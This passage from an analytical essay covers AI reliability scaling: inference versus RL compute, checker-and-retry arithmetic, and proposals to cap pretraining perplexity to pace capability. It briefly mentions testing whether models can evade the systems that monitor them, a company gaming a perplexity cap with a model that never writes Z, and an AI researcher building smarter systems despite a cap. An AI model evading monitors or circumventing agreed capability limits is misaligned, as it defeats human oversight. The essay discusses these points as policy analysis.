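The research group Epoch AI took up that last point in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It accepts that, on tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference often costs less than adding RL. But it is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, there were few data points, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one scaling study, a newer RL method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to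 100-fold, so his result depends heavily on a quantity that researchers are trying to improve.

Epoch AI also disputes that high inference costs will last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score, at roughly a third of the cost. Very roughly, the cost of a given level of capability falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who adds reliability through inference today would pay much less for it later. However, Epoch AI warns that small distilled models can look better on benchmarks than they are in use.

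Its response directly contradicts the limit argument on one point, claiming that RL makes possible some tasks that the model could not have done before with any amount of inference. It gives many of METR's tasks as examples but doesn't report the repeated sampling of base models that would establish this.

### Training compute in 2026

Public information about the newest training runs is sparse. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train. Ord estimated that pretraining took around 10^25 FLOPs for models from the time of o3. The Claude figure doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from it whether RL compute has kept growing faster than pretraining compute, as it should under the joint scaling law from the chess experiments.

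Pretraining progress also doesn't depend only on compute. Outside estimates of Claude's training compute had been much higher, and Faisal attributes the gap to algorithms improving faster than computing power grew. Better algorithms may also help explain OpenAI's rapid fall in loss during 2026, but its graph plots loss against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against training FLOPs, which would show how much of the fall came from larger runs.

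This affects Nesov's forecast that gains would slow after 2028, which starts from the growth of computing power. If developers can lower pretraining loss substantially through better methods and data, slower growth in computing power needn't slow progress in pretraining by the same amount, even if pretraining limits reliability.

### Checking, retrying and declining

Developers can also add nines after training by having a program or a second model check each answer. If the check fails, the system tries again or declines to answer. Epoch AI points out that Ord's estimates mostly leave out methods like this, in which a model makes several attempts and keeps the best, so the returns to inference may be higher than he calculated.

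How much checking helps depends on the checker's error rates. Suppose a model gets each task right 90% of the time, and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. On each attempt, there is an 85.5% chance that the answer is correct and accepted, a 0.5% chance that it is wrong and accepted, and a 14% chance that it is rejected. Of the accepted answers, 99.4% are correct. The checker multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 95/5 = 19, which adds more than one nine. If the model retries until an answer is accepted, it makes an average of 1.16 attempts per task.

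More retries won't raise the 99.4%, because each accepted answer is equally likely to be wrong. Getting from 90% to 99.9% would require a checker that accepts 95% of correct answers but fewer than about 1 in 115 wrong ones.

The benefit also depends on coverage. The table compares this model with one that always solves 90% of tasks and never solves the other 10%. Both start at 90% accuracy.

| Method | Inconsistent model: correct / wrong / declined | Model with gaps: correct / wrong / declined |
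|---|---|---|
| No checker | 90% / 10% / 0% | 90% / 10% / 0% |
| One attempt, then decline | 85.5% / 0.5% / 14% | 85.5% / 0.5% / 14% |
| Up to three attempts, then decline | 99.1% / 0.6% / 0.3% | 90.0% / 1.4% / 8.6% |
| Retry until the checker accepts | 99.4% / 0.6% / 0% | 90% / 10% / 0% |

Retrying nearly eliminates failure for the inconsistent model, but it gives the model with gaps no correct answers beyond the original 90%. With unlimited retries, the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer on every task the model with gaps can't do. That model can gain nines only by declining to answer some tasks. With one attempt, 99.4% of the answers it gives are correct, but 14% of tasks get no answer.

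Whether handing requests back to a person counts as reliability depends on the use. A customer may prefer an agent that hands back one request in seven over one that gets one in ten wrong, but a company that wants to automate the whole job will still need the missing coverage.

The calculation assumes that the checker is equally likely to catch any wrong answer, which is optimistic. On the prompts that Yang found locked, a model gives the same wrong answer repeatedly, and a checker with similar training may accept it. If the checker accepts half of the wrong answers instead of 5%, accuracy after retrying rises only from 90% to 94.5%. Test suites and proof checkers avoid this problem, although a test suite can still miss bugs. Retrying also doesn't help after a mistake that can't be undone.

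### Capping pretraining to cap capability

Step 5 has become a practical question in AI policy. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and that nobody cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman then called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they backed perplexity as a shared measure but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't.

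A cap on pretraining loss would limit reliability only to the extent that reliability depends on pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

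According to Faisal, Kaplan supported the argument with OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of about 0.876 and scored 137. A cap set between GPT-4.5's loss and the others' would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

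The same figures show that pretraining matters too, since GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 10 points without o1's reasoning training. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to set a floor under capability but not a ceiling, whereas the argument that pretraining limits reliability requires a ceiling. These results don't rule one out, because it might lie far above o3's score. But they show that OpenAI had not reached it with GPT-4o's level of pretraining, and GPT-5.2's longer time horizon suggests that the company still hadn't by the end of 2025.

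Kaplan also worried that a cap might lead companies to pretrain smaller models and put them through heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. According to Lorica, Kaplan also replied that companies could use the waiting time to improve their training methods. Kaplan preferred to combine measures of capability after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

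Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) share several of these concerns in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but still favor the cap as one measure among others. Pachocki himself had listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's weaknesses. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat, for example with a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

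They are unsure how much future post-training progress depends on better base models. They find it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. A developer could learn more about this by giving an older base model the full reinforcement learning used for a 2026 model and measuring how far it falls short of that model, at 80% success or higher as well as at 50%.
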